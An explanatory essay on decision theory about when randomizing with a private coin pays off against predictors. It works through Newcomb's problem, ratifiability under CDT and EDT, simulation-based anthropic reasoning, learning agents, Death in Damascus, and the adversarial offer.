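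The limit also holds for an unreliable predictor, provided it is no more likely to fill the box for a randomizer than for a sure one-boxer. Without that condition, the gain could be far larger. If the predictor put the million in only for people who toss coins, tossing one would be worth almost the whole million. Bell and colleagues give an abstract decision problem of this sort, in which both acts lose value as the agent's probabilities move away from an even split, and one act is always worth 1 more than the other. The best policy takes the better act with probability 101/200. But a problem in which the predictor rewards coin-tossers is quite different from Newcomb's, where the million is supposed to go to people expected to take one box.

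Randomizing gains money only if it lowers the chance of a full box by less than (K/M)(1 − p). For the plan with two coins, this limit is 0.00025, so if tossing the coins causes one extra empty box per 4,000 games, the expected gain is zero.

Where f is smooth, there is a simple test for whether a little randomizing pays. The slope of the payoff is M f′(p) − K. Starting from p = 1, taking both boxes slightly more often raises the payoff if

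f′(1) < K/M = 0.001.

Mirroring has a slope of 1, which is a thousand times the limit of 0.001. Under the imperfect mirroring rule, the slope is 2α − 1. This is below 0.001 only when α is below 0.5005, and then taking both boxes for sure earns more than randomizing.

The same figure also determines how confident an agent must be about the rule. Suppose the agent thinks Omega probably uses a threshold at one half, but might mirror instead, with chance s. For p above one half, the overall chance of a full box is then 1 − s(1 − p), a line with slope s, so tossing coins is worthwhile only if s is below one in a thousand. If Omega might instead follow the penalty rule, the chance of that must be below one in 4,000 for the plan with two coins to be worthwhile. That seems like a lot of confidence to need in how Omega predicts for a gain of $250.

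A smooth rule can pass the slope test, but the gains are often tiny. If a predictor runs two independent copies of the agent and leaves the box empty only when each takes both boxes, then f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², which is flat at p = 1. The best plan is to take both boxes with probability 1/2,000, which earns an average of 25 cents more than always taking one box. If the predictor instead fills the box only when both copies take one box, then f(p) = p². The slope at p = 1 is 2, and any randomizing loses money.

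Two curves from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* illustrate the same contrast. They describe how one prisoner's chance of cooperating depends on the probability p chosen by her twin, but a predictor could use either as a filling rule:

- With f(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), a fair coin is worth about $707,600, well above the average of the two plain acts. But the slope at p = 1 is about 0.42, so taking one box for sure is still best, at about $948,700.
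- With f(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, which could arise from a predictor that runs three simulations and usually follows the majority, the slope at p = 1 is zero. Taking both boxes once in 4,000 times then gains about 12 cents.

Larger gains require a predictor that knows p quite precisely and applies a threshold well below 1. If the predictor has to estimate p by sampling, its response varies continuously with p, as Bell and colleagues point out. Suppose it runs the agent 1,000 times, with a fresh coin each time, and fills the box if more than half the runs end in one-boxing. An agent with p = 0.51 finds the box empty about 27% of the time, and the expected loss is far larger than the gain from randomizing. Its best plan is to raise p to about 0.57, where the chance of an empty box is a few in a million and the gain over sure one-boxing is about $425. With more runs, the agent could move p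 closer to one half and gain closer to $500. So under a threshold rule, the predictor becomes easier to exploit as its estimate of p improves.

### What EDT and CDT recommend

If the agent chooses p itself, EDT treats each value as evidence about the contents of the box and recommends the p with the highest u(p). This is p = 1 against a predictor that foresees the outcome, mirrors, or applies the penalty rule. Against a predictor that uses a threshold, EDT favors a p just above it, but no value is best because the agent can always go a little closer. Bell and colleagues note that a best policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities, but may not exist when the response jumps.

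CDT still recommends p = 0 under all of these rules if the agent chooses p after the predictor has acted. Neal observes that mirroring "preserv[es] the point of Newcomb's problem", because EDT still recommends taking one box for sure and CDT still recommends taking both for sure. With a threshold at one half, the two theories still disagree, but EDT now recommends taking both boxes almost half the time.

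A CDT agent will also choose the p with the highest u(p) if it can fix p before the predictor gets its information, which may be long before the predictor fills the box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Against that predictor, CDT recommends two-boxing at every moment of the agent's life, even if the boxes are still empty when the agent makes its plan.

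## Would an agent that chose to randomize stand by the result?

Suppose an agent faces a predictor with a threshold at one half, and plans to toss two coins and take both boxes only if both land tails. Its p is 0.75, so the million is in the opaque box. One coin lands heads. To follow its plan, the agent must now take only the opaque box and leave the $1,000 in the transparent one.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, as it always does once nobody can change the contents. EDT now recommends the same, because this agent already knows its own p and can deduce that the opaque box is full, like Neal's player who has settled on 0.8. Neither the result of the toss nor the act gives the agent any more evidence about the contents. Under either theory, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000.

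An agent that reasons like this will take both boxes however the coins land. Its p is therefore 0, and since the predictor knows p, the opaque box is empty. The agent hoped to earn $250 more than a sure one-boxer but receives $1,000.

One could object that this argument treats p = 0.75 as known while considering an act that would be evidence against it. The predictor's estimate of p covers everything it can find out about the agent, including any tendency to ignore the coins. If the predictor could have foreseen that the agent would ignore them, then ignoring them is strong evidence that the million isn't there, and EDT recommends following the coins. This seems right for an agent who is still unsure whether it will follow them. But the surer it becomes that it will, the more taking the second box against the coins looks like a fluke nobody could have foreseen. In that case the million is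 there anyway, and taking the second box adds $1,000. A sure one-boxer doesn't have quite the same problem, because she can be certain that p = 1 only if she has ruled out taking both boxes, while an agent who randomizes has to keep both acts open.

So to collect the gain, the agent needs a way to commit to the result, such as a machine that reads the coins and hands over the right boxes. An EDT agent would set the machine just above the threshold at any time, but a CDT agent would do so only before the predictor examined it.

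### Judging the plan and judging the act

The two-coin plan looks good *ex ante*, before the situation arises. At that stage the agent compares whole policies and lets the contents of the box vary with p. Once the coins have landed, it compares acts and treats the contents as fixed at whatever its policy implies.

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* defines this precisely for policies that include probabilities. An agent that expects to follow a policy considers what each act would cause if it did that act on this one occasion and followed the policy on every other. The policy is ratifiable if every act it might select is best, or tied for best. A mixture of two acts can therefore be ratifiable only if they are tied. This resembles an equilibrium in game theory, where no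 player wants to deviate once everyone's expectations are correct.

With a predictor that knows p and can't foresee the toss, the test is easy to apply to Newcomb's problem. An agent who expects to follow p assigns these values:

- one-boxing = f(p) × M
- two-boxing = f(p) × M + K

With the box's contents held fixed, one-boxing and two-boxing never have equal expected payoffs, whatever rule the predictor uses to fill the box, so no mixture of the two is ratifiable. Neither is one-boxing for certain. The only ratifiable policy is two-boxing for certain (p = 0), which earns $1,000 if the predictor leaves the box empty for agents who do so.

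Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the opposite answer. It treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and recommends the output with the best overall results, counting every effect of the procedure, including its effect on the predictor's forecast. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes this kind of theory as one on which the agent's choice influences both the act and the contents of the box.

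For the agent with two coins, the procedure has to cover what to do if a coin lands heads and if neither does. A procedure of taking both boxes in either case would have p = 0, and the box would be empty. So the agent should follow the coins, even with the boxes in front of it. This works only if the theory evaluates whole policies. If it compared only taking one box with taking both, the agent would be choosing between p = 1 and p = 0 and would never arrive at a mixture.

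The agent thereby gives up $1,000 while certain that the other box is full, as it would be if both boxes were transparent. Whether that is irrational depends on whether we assess the act or the policy, and people who disagree about Newcomb's problem mostly disagree about this too.

It is also possible to keep CDT and change what the agent believes about its own situation.

### Three imperfect simulations

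Neal would take one box against a predictor that simulates his thoughts in detail, since he might himself be the simulation. He assumes that such a simulation would be conscious, and that nothing in its experience would reveal what it was. A participant therefore gives each possibility a probability of one half. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real box. For CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

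½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

This also assumes that a simulated participant wants the real one to get the money. Without that concern, she should decide as if she were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal considers such indifference bizarre, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which she is. A stronger objection is that a simulation might not be conscious, since a conscious participant could then conclude that she is real. Neal accepts that the prediction should then be treated like one based on statistics, where he would take both boxes.

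An agent has no reason to randomize if the predictor runs only one simulation. But a predictor that can't measure a brain perfectly might run several simulations, with some randomness in each, and go by the majority. Neal analyzes a case with three simulations, where all the variation comes from deliberate randomizing. The real participant and each simulation independently take one box with probability p.

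The box is full if at least two of the three simulations take one box. There are three ways for exactly two to do so, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three, with probability p³. The chance of a full box is therefore

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

and the expected payoff is Mq + K(1 − p). To find the best p, set the slope of the payoff to zero:

6Mp(1 − p) − K = 0, so p(1 − p) = K/6M = 1/6,000.

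The maximum is at p = 0.999833, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. Compared with always one-boxing, this gains an average of 16.7 cents from the transparent box but loses 8.3 cents because two simulations occasionally take both boxes in the same game, leaving the real participant with an empty opaque box. The net gain is about eight cents, which Neal admits may seem underwhelming.

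More interesting is whether the participant would stand by this policy while deliberating. There are now three simulations and one real person, so she has a 1/4 chance of being real, and taking one box then costs her $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, and then her choice matters only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing, as she sees it, is

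¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

This is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, the same equation as before. The expression is one quarter of the slope of the expected payoff, so the two always have the same sign. At p = 0.999833 she is indifferent between the two acts and has no reason to override the draw. EDT and CDT agree here because her beliefs about the others depend on the p she chose, not on the outcome of her draw.

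| p | Expected payoff | Advantage of one-boxing while deliberating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | −$250 |
| 0.999833 | $1,000,000.08 | $0 |
| 0.999 | $999,998.00 | $1,248.50 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $374,750 |
| 0 | $1,000 | −$250 |

Neal points out that the policy also corrects itself. If the agent considers a slightly higher p, the other simulations almost never disagree, so her vote hardly ever counts and she prefers to take both boxes. If she considers a slightly lower p, they disagree more often and she prefers to take only one.

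But the last row of the table shows that always two-boxing is also ratifiable, though it earns only $1,000. If everyone else is certain to take both boxes, no single simulation can change the majority, so she may as well take both too. The equation has a second solution, at about p = 0.000167, where she is again indifferent and the expected payoff is $999.92, the lowest possible. So a participant who starts near the best policy will stay there, but one who expects everyone to take both boxes has no reason to do anything else.

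### Does this work for predictors in general?

The three-simulation case assumes that the predictor works in a particular way. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines how far the idea extends. It allows any number of "dependants", parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A predictor is one example, and a similar-minded twin would be another. For the predictor, the filling rule f describes how its behaviour depends on p.

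The agent should first work out how likely it is to be a simulation. This was easy with Neal's three simulations, because all of them always exist. It is harder with the 75% accurate predictor, which simulates the agent only if the predictor's own coin lands tails. On one view, called halfing, the agent learns nothing about the coin from finding itself in front of the boxes, so tails still has probability 1/2 and the agent has a 1/4 chance of being a simulation. On the other view, called thirding, the agent weights each possibility by the expected number of agents in it, so tails has probability 2/3 and the agent has a 1/3 chance of being a simulation.

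With the usual amounts of money, CDT recommends one box to both halfers and thirders. But suppose the transparent box held $400,000. Always taking one box would still be the best policy, worth $750,000 against $650,000 for always taking both. A halfer expects one-boxing to gain ¼ × $1,000,000 and lose ¾ × $400,000, a net loss of $50,000, and so would take both. A thirder expects to gain about $67,000 by taking one. Here CDT gives a thirder, but not a halfer, a reason to stand by the best policy, and the paper builds on this difference.

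The paper then looks for filling rules that could come from simulations. If a predictor runs a fixed number of independent simulations and decides whether to fill the box based on their choices, f is a polynomial in p, like Neal's 3p² − 2p³. Many rules, such as f(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), aren't polynomials. But applying CDT only requires knowing how a small change in p would affect the chance that the box is filled, and near any given p, a few imaginary simulations can reproduce that effect for any smooth rule.

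The main theorem applies when every dependant responds smoothly to the agent's policy. In that case, the agent can have beliefs about where it is that lead CDT to endorse exactly those policies that no small shift towards any act would improve. The best policy is always one of them, so a CDT agent with these beliefs can stand by it.

For Newcomb's problem, a short calculation shows why this works. Let the agent give a weight of 1 to being the real agent and a weight of w to being the predictor's forecast, so that their probabilities are 1/(1 + w) and w/(1 + w). If it is the forecast, one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the chance of a full box by f′(p)/w, according to the paper's definitions. The overall advantage of one-boxing is then

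[M f′(p) − K] / (1 + w).

The top line is the slope of the expected payoff u(p). Under these beliefs, a mixture is ratifiable if the slope is zero at its value of p, sure one-boxing is ratifiable if the slope is zero or positive at p = 1, and sure two-boxing is ratifiable if the slope is zero or negative at p = 0. Against a mirroring predictor, only sure one-boxing is ratifiable. With w = 3, the formula gives Neal's result.

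The theorem doesn't select the best policy, though. One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in which Theodora decides twice and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's chance of cooperating each time depends on Dorothea's as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually followed the majority. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Three policies are ratifiable for Dorothea: never cooperating, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. The last is the best policy, with an expected payoff of about 2.19, against 2.08 for either always or never cooperating. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst of all her possible policies, at about 1.68.

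It is also unclear whether the beliefs are reasonable. For predictors that don't run simulations, the paper suggests that the agent might still identify with the prediction, because only behaviour and function matter to whether something could be oneself. That seems implausible for a predictor that looks up people's education and blood pressure in a table. The paper also allows infinitely many choices of the weight w, and any sufficiently large value gives the same verdicts, since w only appears in the bottom line of the formula. If an agent can double its probability of being the predictor's forecast without changing anything it does, that number is hard to take seriously as a belief. The theorem seems more convincing as a proof that CDT and the best policy are compatible than as an account of what someone facing the boxes should think.

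### Where the argument fails

The theorem requires a smooth response, but a threshold rule has a jump. On either side of the jump f is flat, so the slope of the expected payoff is −K and the agent wants to lower p. These beliefs therefore give an agent with p = 0.51 no reason to keep it, however profitable its plan was beforehand.

Other beliefs wouldn't solve the problem in general. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves that when the response can jump, there is a decision problem with a single best policy that CDT can't endorse under any reasonable beliefs of this kind. Reasonable beliefs must give some probability to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to situations that can't occur under the agent's policy. They also can't depend on the payoffs.

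The last requirement is already hard to meet in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box at exactly p = 1/2, so that a fair coin is the best policy. For the agent to be indifferent at that point, its probability of being real, multiplied by K, must equal a fixed fraction of M. A given set of beliefs meets this condition for at most one ratio of K to M. If the transparent box held $2,000 instead of $1,000, the agent would no longer be indifferent.

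A predictor that estimates p by sampling has no such jump. Against the one that runs the agent 1,000 times and follows the majority, the best policy was p of about 0.57. An agent who thinks it may be any of the 1,000 runs or the real participant has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being real, so taking one box costs it about a dollar on average. If it is one of the runs, its choice matters only when exactly 500 of the other 999 end in one-boxing. That has about a one in a million chance of happening, so taking one box also gains it about a dollar on average. The two amounts balance, so this agent can stand by the result without any commitment, provided it believes that it is almost certainly a simulation.

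The theorem also requires the agent and its dependants to randomize independently. If the coins of all three simulations and the real participant in Neal's example always land the same way, the box is full exactly when the participant takes one box, so the best policy is to take one box for sure. But no single simulation can change the majority, since the other two always agree with each other. Taking one box therefore looks $250 worse than taking both at every p, and CDT recommends taking both, although it recommended taking one when there was only one simulation. It is odd that adding two redundant copies should reverse the advice, and whether it does may depend on how one counts them. Neal asks whether two identical runs of an AI would be two conscious beings or one, and whether the answer matters for anything. It would matter here, because three identical simulations that counted as one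 being would decide the prediction together.

The same problem arises in the game of two boxes or neither, where matching coins make it best to take neither. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* points out that an agent who might be the real one always prefers the box the copy is less likely to take.

### What a learning agent settles on

So far the agent has known the filling rule and worked out what to do, but an agent trained by reward may know nothing about predictors. In value-based reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward follows each act, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable.

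If the agent's policy settles, the agent's estimates settle at what each act earns under that policy. The agent then moves towards the better act, so the policy can remain stable only if every act it still uses is among the best. The agent never compares one policy with another.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, whatever the learner's policy. A learner that starts with an even split finds that taking both pays better, so it does that more often. The predictor matches the learner's probability of taking one box, so it then fills the box less often. The rewards for both acts fall, but the gap between them remains 5. The learner can only settle on always taking both boxes, which earns 5, although always taking one would earn 10.

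Using a threshold or a majority of simulations wouldn't change this. As long as the predictor responds only to p, a learner that gets its rewards from real games always finds that the transparent box adds K. It wouldn't learn Neal's p = 0.999833 either, because the reason for taking one box there is that the agent might be a simulation, and the rewards from real games don't reflect that possibility. If the predictor can foresee the outcome of the toss, the learner finds that taking one box is followed by the larger reward, so it learns to take one box.

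Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting. This depends on randomizing, because an agent that can't randomize may have no ratifiable policy. But in some problems a learning agent normally can't converge to the ratifiable policy, and since it can't converge to any other policy either, it never settles on one.

Neal's three-simulation case includes a ratifiable policy that an agent would keep only if it started exactly there. The participant is indifferent at p = 0.000167, but a slightly higher p gives her a reason to raise it further, and a slightly lower p gives her a reason to reduce it to zero. She can still end up at one of the two other ratifiable policies. With three or more acts, however, the only ratifiable policy could be unstable in this way. The agent might then cycle around it indefinitely, like a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps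 switching to whatever would have beaten the opponent's recent moves.

Agents that learn this way therefore fail to find the best policy, however long they train. Aryal and colleagues take the result as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies directly instead of learning a value for each act. Such an agent can find that one-boxing earns more. But if it chooses again after the toss by comparing acts, treating its own p as known, it will prefer to take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

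## When does a coin the predictor cannot foresee pay off?

In Newcomb's problem, a sure one-boxer wants the predictor to be right about her, and a coin can usually add no more than $500 to her million. A private coin can be worth far more in problems where the agent loses whenever the predictor is right, because it stops the predictor from being right more than half the time.

### Death in Damascus

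In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Gibbard and Harper turned an old story into a problem of this kind. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew he would find the man in Aleppo. According to *Death in Damascus*, an online transcription of the passage, Gibbard and Harper pointed to a 1934 play by Somerset Maugham but thought the story was much older.

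To turn this into a decision problem, they gave Death an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The man knows this and knows that the book lists him for tomorrow.

Nothing he does now can change the entry. But if he is sure he will stay in Damascus, he should expect the book to list Damascus, so Aleppo looks safe, and if he is sure he will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks safe. Neither choice is ratifiable, whereas two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. EDT doesn't help him much either. According to Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an evidential theorist expects to die whichever city he chooses, so he picks the one where his last day will be more comfortable.

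Now give the man a fair coin that Death can't foresee. Let h be the chance that he goes to Damascus, and g the chance that the book says Damascus. He survives if he and the book disagree, and the toss is independent of the book, so his chance of survival is

h(1 − g) + (1 − h)g.

At h = 1/2, this is 1/2 whatever g is. If Death is right 99% of the time about people who simply choose, the coin raises the man's chance of survival from 1% to 50%. He doesn't have to keep the plan secret, because knowing that he will toss a fair coin doesn't help Death.

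The man can also stick to the result of the toss. Arbital raises the concern that someone who decides at random will turn back when he notices he is heading for Aleppo. He would have a reason to turn back if the toss were evidence about what the book says, but the toss of a private coin is not. If he thought both entries equally likely before the toss, he still does afterwards.

All this depends on the predictor being unable to foresee the coin's result. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a man who decides with a coin that looks random to him but whose result Death knows in advance. He stays about half the time and flees otherwise, but he dies every time.

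A bet described by Arbital brings out the difference. For $1, the man can buy a ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he thinks his coin gives him an even chance, he will buy it. With a private coin he is right to, since the ticket gains him $4.50 on average. With a coin that Death foresees, he always loses the dollar as well as his life. (Philosophers disagree about whether CDT would let him pay for a private coin.)

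### Matching pennies

Without the camel, this game is matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. Death wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ.

The agent can guarantee a 1/2 chance of winning by tossing a private fair coin, as in the formula above, however skilful the predictor is. She can't guarantee more, because even a predictor with no skill can toss a fair coin too, and it will match her choice half the time whatever she does. She might win more often against a predictor with a known habit, such as playing heads 60% of the time. But to exploit the habit she has to favour tails, and a predictor who foresees that will win more than half the time.

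A biased coin costs her something, and how much depends on how the predictor responds. These are the agent's chances of winning, or the man's chances of survival, if the predictor knows the bias:

| Chance of heads (Damascus) | Predictor foresees the toss | Predictor picks the likelier side | Predictor mirrors the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% | 48% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 25% | 37.5% |
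| 0.9 | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Against a predictor that picks the likelier side, each percentage point of bias in the coin lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point. Against a mirroring predictor, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time lowers it by only a fiftieth of a percentage point. In Newcomb's problem, however, randomizing was expensive against a mirroring predictor and could be profitable against one with a threshold at one half.

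People who try to be random without a coin are usually quite biased. Aaronson's key-guessing program was right at least 70% of the time against most people, which would cost them an average of at least 40 cents a round in matching pennies with $1 stakes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by predicting its human opponents. It had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

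### The adversarial offer

Unlike Death in Damascus, Oesterheld and Conitzer's own example, the adversarial offer, lets the agent decline to choose either option. A seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Oesterheld and Conitzer first assume that the buyer has no private coin.

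If he buys a box, it contains the money only if the seller was wrong about him. His expected payoff is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Refusing costs nothing, so EDT recommends refusing.

CDT recommends buying. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so the buyer asks how likely each box is to be full, without treating his own choice as evidence. Let e₀, e₁ and e₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected no purchase, a purchase of box 1, and a purchase of box 2. Then

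- chance that box 1 is full = e₀ + e₂
- chance that box 2 is full = e₀ + e₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + e₀. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more, and buying that box seems to gain the buyer at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. But he loses 25 cents on average. He can expect to regret the purchase, because once he has picked a box, he will realize that the seller probably predicted his choice and that the box is worth only 75 cents.

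The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can make a profit on average with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). For example, if she is right 51% of the time and the prize is $2.02, the buyer expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average.

The usual defence of two-boxing, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, is harder to use here. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that a problem could be rigged against any decision theory by paying people who follow a different one. But their buyer chose a deal that loses him money when he could have kept it all, which is different from missing out on a prize meant for somebody else.

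### Giving the buyer a private coin

Suppose the buyer picks a box by tossing a fair coin that the seller can't predict. His chance of getting a full box is the average of the two chances above, (1 + e₀)/2. This is at least 1/2, so he gains at least 50 cents on average, and exactly 50 cents if the seller was sure he would buy something. The CDT buyer's estimate, which was too optimistic before, is now correct, and the seller loses money on the average sale.

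The coin doesn't need to be fair. Suppose the buyer takes box 1 with probability h, at least 1/2, and the seller knows h and predicts the likelier box. The buyer's expected payoff is then 3(1 − h) − 1 dollars, so he makes money on average as long as h is below two thirds. At h = 0.75, he loses 25 cents on average, just like the buyer without a coin, because the seller is right about him 75% of the time.

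However, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a CDT buyer never strictly prefers to toss the coin, and will consider tossing it only if the boxes seem equally good. Even then, he may break the tie another way, such as by taking the box that comes first alphabetically, and a seller who knows this can still take his money. And if the seller always adds one cent to box 1, it isn't clear that the buyer should still be indifferent between the boxes.

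Requiring the choice to be ratifiable fixes this. Without a private coin, the buyer has no ratifiable option. If he is sure he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he is sure he will refuse, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. With a private coin, the only ratifiable option is to take each box with probability one half, which is also the profitable option.

The coin also matters in a longer version of the problem. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A CDT buyer without a coin expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have refused both offers and kept all his money. A buyer who expects to use a private coin on Tuesday expects to gain 50 cents on average, so he has no reason to pay. But a buyer who has such a coin and expects to break ties alphabetically instead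 of flipping it should still pay.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention a cautious kind of CDT agent that considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by its worst case. Without a coin, this agent refuses to buy, because either box might be the empty one. With a coin, it would probably buy. If the two sets of probabilities are mirror images, a fair coin has an even chance of finding the full box under both, so its worst case is an expected gain of 50 cents. The agent would then strictly prefer the coin to every plain act, which Icard showed to be impossible with a single set of probabilities.

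### Sellers who punish the coin

The seller can adopt a penalty rule like Nozick's and leave both boxes empty if she expects the buyer to randomize. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that she should be able to predict the decision to toss a coin just as well as she predicts any other decision. Under this rule, if she predicts that the buyer will toss a coin, the buyer pays $1 for an empty box.

Death can be in only one city, so the man always has a safe city to go to. The guarantee of one half holds only if the predictor must leave one of the agent's options good, as Death must. The seller can make both options bad, so the guarantee doesn't hold against her.

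But she doesn't necessarily profit. A buyer who thinks she expects him to toss a coin will think the boxes are probably empty, so under CDT he should refuse. Once again no option is ratifiable, because if he is sure he will randomize, he prefers not to buy, and if he is sure he won't buy, he prefers to buy.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore describe a seller who watches the buyer as well as predicting his choice. If she sees him take out a coin, or detects the brain activity of someone reciting a counting rhyme, she removes the money from the boxes. Tossing the coin then *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT advises against it. The buyer goes back to picking a box without the coin and loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to consider this monitoring less realistic than the prediction.

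They also suggest that the seller leave the boxes empty when she expects randomizing, but raise the prize to match the buyer's pessimism. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that both boxes are empty, at least one box still has a 10% chance of being full, so a prize of $11 will tempt him. The seller makes a profit if the box he buys is full less than one time in eleven. She therefore needs much better information about him than in the original offer, where she could be wrong a quarter of the time.

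So a private coin defeats the original seller but not every seller, and some buyers have no such coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention the example of a computer program that always does the same thing in the same situation and whose code the seller can read.

### When the predictor runs a copy

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* analyzes a version of the adversarial offer in which the predictor simulates a copy of the agent. Each box again costs $1. If the copy takes one box, the predictor leaves that box empty and puts $3 in the other. If the copy takes neither, the predictor puts $3 in one of the boxes at random. The agent and the copy follow the same policy, so the agent's payoff from randomizing depends on whether they also get the same random draws.

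Suppose they draw independently. An agent that always buys, and takes box 1 with probability h, finds the $3 whenever its draw differs from the copy's. This happens with probability 2h(1 − h), so its expected payoff is

6h(1 − h) − 1 dollars.

The best policy is to take each box half the time, which earns 50 cents. Favoring one box earns less, but still makes money if h is between about 0.21 and 0.79. This range is wider than it is against the seller who knows h and bets on the more likely box.

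If the copy's coin instead always lands the same way as the agent's, the copy takes whichever box the agent takes, and that box is empty. Every purchase then loses the full dollar, however random the coin looks to the agent, so the best policy is to refuse to buy.

Some predictors might reproduce the agent's draw only some of the time. If the copy gets the agent's draw with probability s and an independent one otherwise, a fair coin is worth 50 cents minus $1.50 × s, so it pays when s is below one third.

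CDT has trouble with the shared draws even if the agent thinks it may be the copy. Suppose the agent is sure that both it and its counterpart will refuse. Then the $3 is in a random box, so if the agent is real, it expects to gain 50 cents by buying a box. If it is the copy, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't buy. The agent therefore wants to buy, and if it does, it loses a dollar.

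In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) use a simpler version for an artificial agent. The safe option always pays ½. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on the same problem, picks the safe option, and 0 if it doesn't. They assume that the agent doesn't randomize, so the risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, and the safe option is better.

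With private randomness, the agent can do slightly better than by always playing safe, which earns ½. If it takes the risky option with probability x and the program's other run draws independently, the expected payoff is (1 − x)(½ + x). This is highest at x = ¼, where it is 9/16. A fair coin would earn only ½. The best odds are uneven because the safe option pays the same whether or not the prediction is right, while the risky one pays only if the other run is likely to play safe. If the runs share their draws, the agent should always play safe.

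### Why Newcomb's problem is different

The table compares an agent's best payoff without a private coin to its payoff from tossing a fair one. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is the 75% accurate one that simulates the agent half the time, and the simulation tosses its own coin.

| Problem | Best result without a private coin | Private fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus, near-perfect Death | almost certain death | 50% chance of survival |
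| Matching pennies for $1, perfect predictor | lose $1 | break even |
| Adversarial offer, 75% accurate seller | $0, by refusing | gain $0.50 |
| Newcomb's problem, 75% accurate predictor | $750,000, by taking one box | $500,500 |

In the three games above Newcomb's, if the predictor is correct, the agent does no better than it would by refusing, when it can refuse. The agent does better if the predictor can only guess its choice. Newcomb's predictor rewards one particular choice, so the agent can get the reward by predictably making that choice. Under most rules for filling the box, an agent that tosses a coin loses much of that reward.

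A committed two-boxer, who expects $251,000 from this 75% accurate predictor, would also earn more by tossing a coin, because the coin would sometimes make her take one box. But she would earn even more by always taking one box.

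## Can an agent's own indecision do the work of a coin?

The man in Damascus may not need a coin. Any reason he finds for going to Aleppo is also a reason to expect Death there, so he could keep changing his mind. If Death can't predict which city he ends up in, his indecision protects him as well as a coin would.

### How deliberation ends in a tie

In the 1980s the philosopher Brian Skyrms built models of this back-and-forth, one of which appears in Harper (1986), *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*. The agent starts with some probability of performing each act and works out what each is worth under CDT. It then shifts probability towards any act that looks better than its present mixture. This shift changes the agent's beliefs about the predictor, so it recalculates.

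Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the man starts out 60% inclined to stay in Damascus. Death is a good predictor, so the man thinks there is a 60% chance that Death will be in Damascus too. Staying is then worth 4, going to Aleppo is worth 6, and his present mixture is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. Aleppo beats the mixture by 1.2. In Skyrms's rule, an act's new probability is

(k × old probability + C) / (k + the sum of C over all acts),

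where C is the amount by which the act beats the present mixture, or zero if it doesn't, and a larger k means a more cautious agent. With k = 10, the probability of staying falls from 0.6 to 6/11.2, or 0.536. The next two rounds bring it to 0.516 and 0.508. It approaches one half, where both cities are worth 5 and the man has no reason to lean further either way.

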